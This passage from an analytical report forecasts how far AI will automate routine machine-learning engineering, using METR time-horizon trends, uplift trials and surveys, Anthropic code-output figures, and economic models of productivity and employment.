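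| Work-year, 80% success, ratio of 10 | September 2029 | June 2032 | June 2036 |

With a slow doubling time, requiring an 80 percent success rate delays the date when AI can complete tasks that take a person a year of work from the early 2030s to the end of the forecast period or later. With the fastest doubling time, the delay is less than a year.

A firm that can detect failures automatically might accept a 50 percent success rate and rerun the agent when it fails. GPT-5's results suggest that retries would help only to a limited extent. If the model always fails a third of the tasks near its horizon, retries cannot raise the success rate for tasks of that length above two-thirds.

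For routine work, a work-month is a more relevant task length than a work-year, because hardly any routine task takes a person a year. One round of experiments on an ad-ranking model at Meta, for example, takes several weeks. By the table's projections, the best public models would reach work-month tasks before 2030 in every case except the one that combines the slowest doubling time with an 80 percent success rate. These projections apply only to the first of the three outcomes, in which AI does most of the routine tasks.

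### Few long tasks and wide error bars

METR has little data on the longest tasks. Its January 2026 set contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the others would take. No task was longer than 30 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but a work-year is still 74 times as long as the longest horizon it reported.

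*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Barry found that leaving out the few tasks whose text is public lowers the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because this removes four machine-learning problems on which the model did very well. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent and raises their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. Errors in the human completion times probably inflate the longest horizons too. Correcting for them might lower those horizons by about 30 percent, though Barry could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 percent.

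One new model's horizon is a poor reason to revise a trend. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. When the Opus 4.6 result came out a few weeks later, Cotra decided that the forecast was much too conservative. But the 27-hour horizon measured in November, on different tasks, is close to the original forecast.

The shape of the curve can also mislead. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60 percent of tasks between one and two hours long, yet METR put its 50 percent horizon at 59 minutes. The model failed every task between two and four hours long, which pulled the whole curve down. The essay argues against drawing large conclusions about AI timelines from 14 tasks.

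Errors of this kind change the projected dates less than one might expect. If the true starting horizon is half the reported one, every date moves one doubling time later. ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous LessWrong contributor, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in those times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which shifts the dates by about four months if *d* is 3.6 and 14 months if *d* is 12. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the measured lengths of those tasks are too short, and the doubling time could be wrong as well.

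The choice of doubling time matters more, since lengthening it from 3.6 to seven months delays the date when AI can complete a work-year task by 21 months. No theory supports the assumption that the rate is constant. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no agreed scale on which each unit is an equal increase. If so, whether progress counts as steady or accelerating depends on the choice of unit.

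There is some evidence that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of two minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with each multiple. The tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the growth in time horizon from GPT-4 (under four minutes) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (about an hour) may have been easier for this reason. This cannot apply to the growth since then, which was all above 30 minutes, yet the horizon still doubled about every four months.

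### Clean tasks and office work

METR's tasks are self-contained and come with precise instructions, and the people it times, whom it compares to new hires or freelancers, have never seen the code before. An engineer who has maintained an ad-ranking system for three years works on it much faster than a newcomer would. Kwa and colleagues measured the difference on a small set of changes to METR's own software, where outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. On that evidence, work that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take an engineer who knows the code 1.5 to 5.4 hours. The ratio presumably shrinks for very long tasks, since a newcomer learns the code along the way.

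Automatic scoring also overstates the agents' abilities. In a March 2026 post in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of public software projects judged that they would reject roughly half of the test-passing code changes written by recent agents. If the same held for METR's tasks, an agent that passes the tests half the time would produce an acceptable change about a quarter of the time.

METR has replied to such criticism that the level of the horizon is uncertain but the trend is reliable. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on clean ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. METR also says that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate every job, partly because most jobs involve other people and goals that no program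 can score.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) also disputes the trend. It compares projections based on METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google have published about AI use in their own work. For comparable models at 80 percent success, the projected horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly than projected between June and October 2026.

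METR's own adjustments make the gap less surprising. Raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 percent means dividing 27 hours by five or ten, which leaves 2.7 to 5.4 hours. Using an experienced engineer's time instead of a newcomer's means dividing again by 5 to 18, which leaves nine to 65 minutes. The companies' figures are at the bottom of that range, assuming the companies timed tasks by how long their own staff would need.

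Some of the remaining difference could come from tasks that are impossible as written, an objection that Naam discusses. Even a few such tasks can greatly shorten the 80 percent horizon. Suppose that, on possible tasks, a model's 80 percent horizon is a fifth of its 50 percent horizon. If 15 percent of all tasks are impossible, the model must complete 94 percent of the rest to succeed on 80 percent overall. On METR's curve, it can do that only for tasks a twenty-fifth as long as its 50 percent horizon.

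The internal figures are closer than METR's to the work done at large technology firms, even though they mostly concern research. From 12 minutes at 80 percent success in November 2026, the horizon would have to double 7.6 times to reach one 40-hour week. That would happen in March 2029 if the doubling time *d* is 3.6 months, May 2031 if it is seven and July 2034 if it is 12. A horizon of one work-month would follow in October 2029, July 2032 or August 2036, respectively. If Naam is right that internal horizons grow more slowly than METR's, the earliest of these dates are too early. The internal figures cover only four months at one company, whereas METR's trend goes back to 2019, but METR's tasks are cleaner.

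### Whether the fast growth can last

According to an argument from early 2026, the length of task that AI can complete has been growing about tenfold a year because of a temporary boost from reinforcement learning, and growth should slow in 2026 or 2027. AI developers used to use only a small part of their computing power for reinforcement learning. A developer that raises that share from 5 to 50 percent gives reinforcement learning ten times as much computing power without increasing the total. The developer can't repeat this increase, because raising the share from 50 to 100 percent would only double the amount. Any further growth would require more total computing power.

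In November 2026, growth in the length of task that AI can complete had not slowed. The length was still doubling every 3.6 months, which is almost exactly tenfold a year. METR has seen no sign of the curve levelling off, and without one, forecasts that assume a ceiling give very different estimates of where it is when the data change only slightly. For models up to March 2025, METR also found that steady doubling fitted the data much better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates towards infinity.

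This is a fair defence of the fit, but it can't establish what happens after 2027. The reinforcement-learning explanation is consistent with where progress has sped up. Epoch AI, a research group, found an acceleration on three measures of capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It found none on a fourth measure, which gives models no outside tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. A program can also check routine machine-learning engineering, so this work should benefit from the fast growth for as long as it lasts.

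A slowdown would also matter less if it came late. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months for one more year and every seven months after that, it would reach about 270 hours in November 2027 and a work-year in July 2029. It would reach a work-year only about ten months later than if the fast rate had continued.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI might also shorten the doubling time by helping to build its successors. The best public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic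 did not pay METR but provided free use of its models for the analysis.

The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. These figures measure how quickly the models improve, not how much more an engineer at Anthropic gets done.

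The estimate drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than rival models. The result also depends on models the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could support a case for a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models make that reading difficult, but they don't rule out a jump combined with faster progress. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) found that a jump at Mythos plus a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits METR's chart quite well.

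METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), but thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and moved their forecast for fully automated AI research to 2027 because of it.

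Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions, and it disclosed that much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation. A dispute about OpenAI shows that causes are hard to separate even when a chart is available. Later in November, METR published an analysis of a sudden improvement in the first stage of OpenAI's model training. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, replied that the company had failed to scale up this stage for two years, so the improvement could reflect two years of ordinary human research taking effect all at once.

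The 1.9-fold acceleration is better applied to the doubling time from before the acceleration. METR's figure for models released from 2023 up to its January revision is 131 days, or 4.3 months. Dividing the more recent 3.6-month doubling time by 1.9 would bring the work-year forward to November 2027, but it would count much of the acceleration twice, because the 3.6 months is based partly on models released since October 2025. If points on the index translate directly into doublings of the time horizon, a 1.9-fold acceleration would shorten the doubling time from 4.3 months to 2.3, and the 1.4-fold figure for all developers would shorten it to 3.1. METR measured 3.6 months, so public models have so far sped up less on time horizons than Anthropic's have on its index, perhaps because the newest internal models are missing from the public trend, or because the two scales don't match.

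The assessment gives good reason to doubt that the doubling time, *d*, will stay constant, but less reason to choose a particular lower value. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. If *d* stayed at 3.6 months, the horizon would reach a work-year in October 2028. Starting from the same 3.6 months, it would do so in April 2028 if each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before, or in April 2029 if each took 10 percent longer.

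## How much AI raises an engineer's output

An agent that can complete a month-long task raises an engineer's output only if the engineer has such tasks to hand over and time to check the results. Uplift is the factor by which access to AI multiplies a worker's output. Estimates of engineers' uplift in early 2026 range from barely above 1 to 13, and much of the spread comes from measuring different things.

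The narrowest measure of how much AI raises an engineer's output is the speedup on a task, which is the time it takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. A second measure is quantity, such as lines of code or the number of experiments. The third is the value to the firm of everything the engineer does, including meetings and decisions that don't involve AI. METR gives the example of an interactive dashboard that a researcher can now build quickly. If it takes one hour instead of two working days, the researcher has worked 16 times as fast and produced a lot of code. But if nobody would have spent two days on that dashboard, it is probably worth little.

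### Trials with and without AI

METR ran its first trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), so the developers worked at about 0.84 times their speed without it. They believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster. This error of some 40 percentage points is a reason to distrust any uplift figure that relies on people's own estimates.

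The best models of early 2025 had time horizons of about an hour, so the result was soon out of date. In August 2025 METR (2026) began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. With AI, tasks took 18 percent less time for the returning developers, a speed uplift of about 1.2, and 4 percent less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning developers and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new ones.

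METR considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One described avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours without AI and two with it. Suppose this developer has one such task and nine others that each take ten hours without AI and nine with it. All ten tasks take 110 hours without AI and 83 with it, an uplift of 1.33. If the developer leaves out the 20-hour task, the trial compares 90 hours with 81 and measures an uplift of 1.11.

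Other problems made the result harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some developers ran several agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken. Some left tasks unfinished when they were assigned at random to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than the measured one, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially. That seems right, but the trial provides little evidence of how large the speed-up is.

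METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants could use AI and had the same task. They had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further on new data. They were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 runs had achieved after eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times over the older model.

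This figure compares two models, so the uplift over working with no AI could be much higher. It also doesn't mean that engineers with Fable 5 get 1.8 times as much done in a day, because optimizing a script gets harder once the easy gains are gone. If the Opus 4.6 group had made little progress in its last three hours, a group with even a slightly better model would have matched its final result much sooner. The task also suits AI unusually well because a single number measures success. Still, speeding up a training script is routine machine-learning engineering, so the pilot is closer to the work this report covers than either of the trials with open-source developers.

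### What engineers report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 depending on the wording. METR asked in one question how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and in another how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. METR had expected the speed estimate to be higher than the value estimates, because people take on extra tasks that AI has made quick to do.

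Respondents also put their value uplift at 1.3 in March 2025 and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR's original trial, which was under way in March 2025, found that AI slowed developers down. The survey and the trial covered different groups, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but the respondents may well have overestimated their gains, as the developers did. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had given at least two answers of tenfold or more. Two of them had public work that METR could check, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains.

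Work logs make it possible to estimate time savings without surveying people. In January 2026, METR collected 5,305 Claude Code session transcripts from seven of its technical staff. A language model used a summary of each session to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts. Dividing this estimate by the time the person actually spent gave time savings of 1.5-fold to 13-fold. The person with the largest saving averaged more than two agents running at once, while the others mostly worked with one.

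METR treats these factors as a soft upper limit on uplift. The language model's time estimates were usually longer than the staff's own, and the transcripts leave out the work people did without Claude Code. The transcripts also include work that wouldn't otherwise have happened. An internal survey at Anthropic put such work at 27 percent of what its employees did with Claude. For one METR employee, it made up about 47 percent of the estimated hours in a sample of eight code changes.

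Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, as with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this figure plausible but probably somewhat high. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, thinks the true figure was far lower. Greenblatt measures the gain by how much faster Anthropic's employees would have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, for the company to be equally happy without AI. With low confidence, Greenblatt guesses about 1.55 times, or 1.75 for research engineering alone.

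Part of this disagreement is about how to convert a gain on some tasks into a gain for the whole job. In an example from METR, a researcher codes for four hours at four times the old speed and spends four hours in meetings. The coding would once have taken 16 hours, so the eight-hour day produces what used to take 20 hours, an uplift of 2.5. This calculation assumes that each extra hour's worth of code is as valuable as the first. If each piece of code needs a fixed amount of meeting time, the researcher has to keep coding and meetings in proportion, and the uplift is only 1/(0.5 + 0.5/4), or 1.6. The two answers assume different elasticities of substitution, which measure how easily more code makes up for less of everything else.

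### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day into the shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before coding agents. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to estimate how an eightfold rise in code would affect an engineer's or researcher's total output.

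The simplest is the Cobb-Douglas model, which multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power:

*Y* = *C*^*s* × *N*^(1 − *s*).

Here *Y* is the value of all the work, *C* is the quantity of code, *N* is the quantity of everything else, and *s* is the share of working time that went to coding before AI. If AI helps only with code, *N* stays the same. When *C* rises by a factor *M*, the value of the work then rises by

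*U* = *M*^*s*.

Kwa assumes that coding took half of the working time. With an eightfold increase (*M* = 8), the uplift *U* is then 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If coding had taken a third of the time, *U* would be 8^(1/3), or 2.

The Cobb-Douglas model fixes the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, at 1. A constant-elasticity model lets it take other values:

*Y* = [*s* × *C*^*ρ* + (1 − *s*) × *N*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

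When *σ* is low, code and other work are like left and right shoes, and more of one is nearly useless without the other. When it is high, they are more like butter and margarine. Kwa assumes that people divide their time so as to get the most value, both before and after AI arrives. If AI multiplies the code they write per hour by *g*, then

*U* = [*s* × *g*^(*σ* − 1) + (1 − *s*)]^(1/(*σ* − 1)) and *M* = *g*^*σ* / *U*^(*σ* − 1).

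Nobody outside Anthropic knows *g*, but *M* is 8, so these two equations give *g* and *U* for any value of *σ*. The first four columns below are Kwa's results. The last column shows what the same formula gives if code written per hour, rather than total code, has risen eightfold.

| *σ* | Implied rise in code per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift if total code rose 8-fold | Uplift if code per hour rose 8-fold |
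|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 | 2.2 |
| 1.0 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 | 2.8 |
| 2.0 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | 4.5 |
| 3.0 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 | 5.7 |

The uplift in the fourth column barely changes because two effects offset each other. If extra code is worth little without other work, people spend less of their time coding, so an eightfold rise in code means AI has made coding extremely fast, which frees many hours for the rest of the job. If extra code is a good substitute for other work, people spend nearly all their time coding. Part of the eightfold rise then comes from the longer hours, so AI must have sped up coding less.

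The two effects cancel almost exactly at 8, which is a coincidence. Near *σ* = 1, raising *σ* by one unit changes the natural logarithm of *U* by about

*s*(1 − *s*) × [−ln *M* + (ln *M*)²/2].

The bracket is zero when ln *M* = 2, or *M* ≈ 7.4, and is still only 0.08 at *M* = 8. It grows with *M*, so the method will become less informative as code output rises. If output per person reached 50 times its old level, the estimated uplift would be 3.7 at *σ* = 0.5 and 13.5 at *σ* = 2. Anyone using code counts in 2030 would first have to find out how engineers divide their time.

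Kwa's result rules out the most pessimistic case, in which *σ* is zero and code and other work have to grow in fixed proportion. In that case, removing all the time spent on coding would at most double both, so code could not rise eightfold unless people were writing code that added nothing.

AI probably speeds up work on low-stakes code more than work on high-stakes code. In a version of the model where the speed-up on high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code, Kwa's uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

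### Verbose and barely useful code

All these figures depend on the assumption that a line of code in 2026 does as much as a line did before. But in METR's first trial, developers wrote more lines when they could use AI. For the ten developers who had tasks both with and without access to AI, code changes were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long with access, and Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central value. Dividing the eightfold increase in lines of code by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase in useful code, for which the model with two kinds of code gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08.

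Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more than this. Output per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code by the end of 2025, and Kwa's impression is that newer models are not much wordier than the ones they replaced. If so, most of the later growth must have some other cause.

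The extra output could be code that hardly matters. At METR, Kwa has seen people build a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redo a project's entire statistical method for one check. A case at Anthropic is more ambiguous. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of their former rate. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Measured by time saved, the gain is enormous. But Anthropic lists the work among things that would not have happened otherwise, so the company had evidently tolerated the errors until fixing them took little effort.

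If coding was half the job, the basic model gives an uplift of 2 only if the amount of useful code rises fourfold. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, thinks it may have risen less. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of what remains has very little value, the increase in useful code is closer to 2.5-fold. The uplift would then be about 1.6, near Greenblatt's guess. Kwa concedes that people may also write more code than is useful because coding has become more fun.

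Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5. It could be too low, since the model leaves out any gain from AI in the half of the job that isn't coding. If AI made that half 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate of 2.8 would rise to 3.2. But Rush's discounts are each modest but multiply together, so an uplift below 2 seems more plausible than Kwa allows. Anthropic could largely settle the question by checking a sample of its merged code for length and use.

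### From staff output to research progress

Even an uplift of 2.8 would not make research 2.8 times as fast, because experiments also need computing power. Redwood Research uses a Cobb-Douglas formula again, this time for labour and computing:

research progress = labour^0.55 × computing^0.45.

If staff work 2.8 times as fast with the same number of processors, research progresses 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, times as fast, where 0.55 is the exponent for labour. Staff would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the rate of progress. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. With those values, research would progress 1.4 or 2.1 times as fast, respectively.

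AI models also improve because developers train them with more computing power each year. Greenblatt attributes about a third of progress to this and two-thirds to better methods. By that split, making research 1.77 times as fast makes overall AI progress about 1.5 times as fast (2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3). The comparable figure from METR's assessment of Anthropic in October 2026, after allowing for causes other than AI, is about 1.7.

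Greenblatt fitted the formula to AI research, but the same constraint affects product teams. Engineers who improve an ad-ranking model share a limited pool of processors, and a change written in minutes may require days of training. The early adopters at Meta now improve about five times as many ranking models per engineer, but the resulting gain in accuracy or revenue could be much smaller.

### Why a share of code is not a share of the job

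Large firms more often publish the percentage of their code that AI writes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 statement by Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generates 50 percent of new code at Google. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before the first release of Claude Code in February 2025. The percentage is much lower among programmers in general. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Code accounted for about 4 percent of all commits (saved sets of changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub.

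The percentage of code written by AI doesn't by itself show whether engineers write less than before. Suppose an engineer at Anthropic used to merge 100 lines a day and now merges 800. If Claude writes 80 percent of them, the engineer writes 160, more than before. The engineer would write fewer than 100 only if Claude's share exceeded 87.5 percent. The actual share at Anthropic, given as "more than 80 percent," may well be that high, and Kwa reports that people now write very little code by hand.

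Coding is also only part of the job. If it took half of an engineer's time and AI wrote half of the code without help, the engineer would save a quarter of the working day. Spending that time on the same mix of work as before would raise output by a factor of 1.33. If AI wrote 80 percent of the code, the factor would be 1.67. In practice, the engineer spends some of the saved time explaining the task, reading the result and asking for changes. Redwood Research notes that people may spend a lot of time learning enough about a problem to tell an agent what to do, and it is unclear whose work that is. For this reason, Greenblatt thinks that, depending on the definition, AI doing 90 percent of the work is far less useful than employees working ten times as fast.

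Anthropic has also published figures more relevant to task automation. It sorted Claude Code sessions into trivial, routine and substantial tasks and open-ended problems, and measured how often Claude clearly succeeded without needing correction. On the open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade had crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some written context and access to the cluster. In about two hours, Claude found the debugging setting responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two to three days.

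This is fairly demanding machine-learning engineering, but 76 percent is not the share of such work that AI has taken over, because engineers choose which problems to give Claude and may keep the ones they expect it to get wrong. Another Claude model judges the sessions, and it may miss a fault that appears only later. Anthropic also has Claude review every proposed change to its code. In a test on past changes, this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website.

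### Better measures of automation

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures that AI companies could track, some of them confidentially. They designed the measures for AI research, but several would also show how far the automation of machine-learning engineering has gone. Firms could list the actions that AI may take without human approval and record the rate of defects in its work at each level of review, which would help show whether AI completes tasks to the required standard. Software that records how employees spend their time would show whether the job has turned into supervision, though it raises privacy concerns. The number and seniority of staff would show whether firms employ fewer people.

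Headcount is among the easiest of these measures to collect, and outsiders can estimate it from public sources. Computing's share of research spending is also easy to collect, and it should rise as AI replaces labour. But it would also rise if a company bought more processors to train larger models, so it means little on its own. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend reading their measures together for reasons like this.

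*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that none of the measures sets a threshold for too much automation or tests whether staff still understand the work. A forecaster can choose a threshold, such as half of all routine work, but testing understanding is harder. If an engineer approved code without understanding it, time-tracking software would still record the time as code review.

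## How higher output per engineer changes hiring and headcount

If AI lets each machine-learning engineer produce 2.8 times as much, a firm could do the same work with 36 percent of its engineers. Or it could hire more, because projects that used to cost too much would become worth doing. The choice depends mostly on how much more engineering work the firm wants once that work is cheaper.

### A model with two numbers

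The simplest model needs only two numbers. *A* is the factor by which output per engineer rises. The elasticity of demand, *e*, is the percentage rise in the amount of engineering work wanted when its cost falls by one percent. If pay stays the same and AI costs next to nothing, a job that took one engineer a week now takes 1/*A* weeks, and its cost falls to 1/*A* of the old level. Suppose the firm passes the saving on, either to customers as lower prices or to its own product teams as cheaper projects. With a constant elasticity, the amount of work wanted rises by a factor of *A*^*e*. Each engineer does *A* times as much of it, so employment changes by a factor of

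*A*^*e* / *A* = *A*^(*e* − 1).

The table gives employment as a percentage of its old level. The first two values of *A* are low and high estimates for Anthropic's staff, and 5.3 is Meta's figure for early adopters of its agent.

| Elasticity of demand | *A* = 1.6 | *A* = 2.8 | *A* = 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 36% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 60% | 43% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 126% | 167% | 230% |

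Whatever the value of *A*, headcount falls if the elasticity *e* is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. A larger *A* makes the change bigger. For headcount to halve, *A* must be at least 2, even if the firm wants no extra work. With *A* at 2.8, headcount falls by at least half only if *e* is below about 0.33. With *A* at 5.3, that threshold rises to about 0.58.

*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a study by two Federal Reserve Board economists, argues that demand for code is more likely to be elastic in the long run, because businesses need time to develop products that use cheaper code. Headcount could therefore dip in the late 2020s and recover by 2035.

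The assumption that AI costs almost nothing is optimistic. If a firm spends half an engineer's pay on AI for each engineer, output per engineer still rises 2.8-fold, but the cost of the work falls only by a factor of 1.87. At an elasticity of 1.5, employment would then fall to 91 percent of its old level, whereas in the basic model it rises to 167 percent.

### Demand for engineering inside a large firm

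Small improvements can bring in a lot of money at a large advertising business. If annual sales are $100 billion, a model change that adds 0.1 percent brings in $100 million a year, enough to pay 200 engineers $500,000 each. A firm would already have funded any project that profitable, so the elasticity of demand for engineers depends on how many projects were just short of paying for themselves. Meta probably has many of these, because many of its smaller ranking models rarely get an expert's attention.

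Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, argue that demand for software in general is highly elastic. The amount of software has grown about a millionfold since the 1950s, and US programming employment from almost nothing to millions. They contrast this with farming, where machines displaced most workers because people can eat only so much more when food gets cheaper. But this evidence covers the whole economy over 70 years, whereas a single firm has a limited number of users and advertising slots. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't expect growth in the number of engineers to make big technology companies bigger. Most software engineers already work outside the software industry, and that share may grow.

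The cost of computing is the main reason to expect a weaker response at large firms. Suppose that engineers' time and computing each make up half the cost of an experiment. Making engineers 2.8 times as productive then cuts the total cost by only 32 percent, because the computing cost stays the same. If the elasticity of demand for experiments is 1.5, the firm runs 79 percent more experiments with 36 percent fewer engineers. Elastic demand for experiments is therefore not enough to keep employment steady, which would take an elasticity of about 2.7.

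Spending on chips may also leave less money for payroll. The four big US cloud companies planned about $733 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to the annual *State of AI Report*, as cited in *Good Night, and Good Luck* (Pallás, 2026). Cutting 10,000 machine-learning engineers who cost $500,000 each would save a company $5 billion a year, less than 3 percent of the four companies' average capital spending. Investors who worry about spending may press for job cuts anyway, but a firm has little financial reason to start with the engineers it needs to make use of the chips.

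### When AI takes over whole tasks

The formula *A*^(*e* − 1) becomes very inaccurate as AI approaches full automation. With an elasticity of 1.5, it predicts ten times as many engineers when *A* is 100 and a hundred times as many when *A* is 10,000. But if AI can do the whole job, the firm can meet any extra demand without employing anyone.

The task-based model of Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo avoids this mistake because it specifies whether people or machines do each task. *Tasks at Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025), a handbook chapter, sets out the model. Production requires a range of tasks, and firms assign each one to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Automation moves some tasks from people to machines, which reduces the labour needed for each unit of output. It also makes the product cheaper, so firms sell more and need more of the tasks that people still do.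 People may also gain new tasks, such as approving an agent's experiment plan and computing budget at Meta.

A simple version shows how the first two effects combine. Let *m* be the share of the original work that still needs an engineer, and suppose that AI does the rest at 5 percent of what engineers used to cost. If every project needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, its cost falls to *m* + 0.05(1 − *m*) of the old level, and employment changes by a factor of

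*m* / [*m* + 0.05(1 − *m*)]^*e*.

| Share of work that still needs an engineer | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 | *e* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 69% | 95% | 131% |
| 25% | 47% | 87% | 162% |
| 10% | 26% | 69% | 181% |
| 5% | 16% | 51% | 164% |
| 1% | 4% | 17% | 69% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With elastic demand, employment rises until AI does about 90 percent of the work and then collapses. The turning point comes when AI accounts for so much of a project's cost that removing more human work hardly makes the project cheaper. A forecaster who saw machine-learning hiring grow from 2026 to 2030 therefore couldn't assume the growth would continue to 2035. With *e* at 1, employment is still at 95 percent of its starting level when AI does half the work, the threshold for calling routine work mostly automated. New tasks would raise all these figures, but nobody can estimate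 in advance by how much.

### Jobs whose tasks depend on one another

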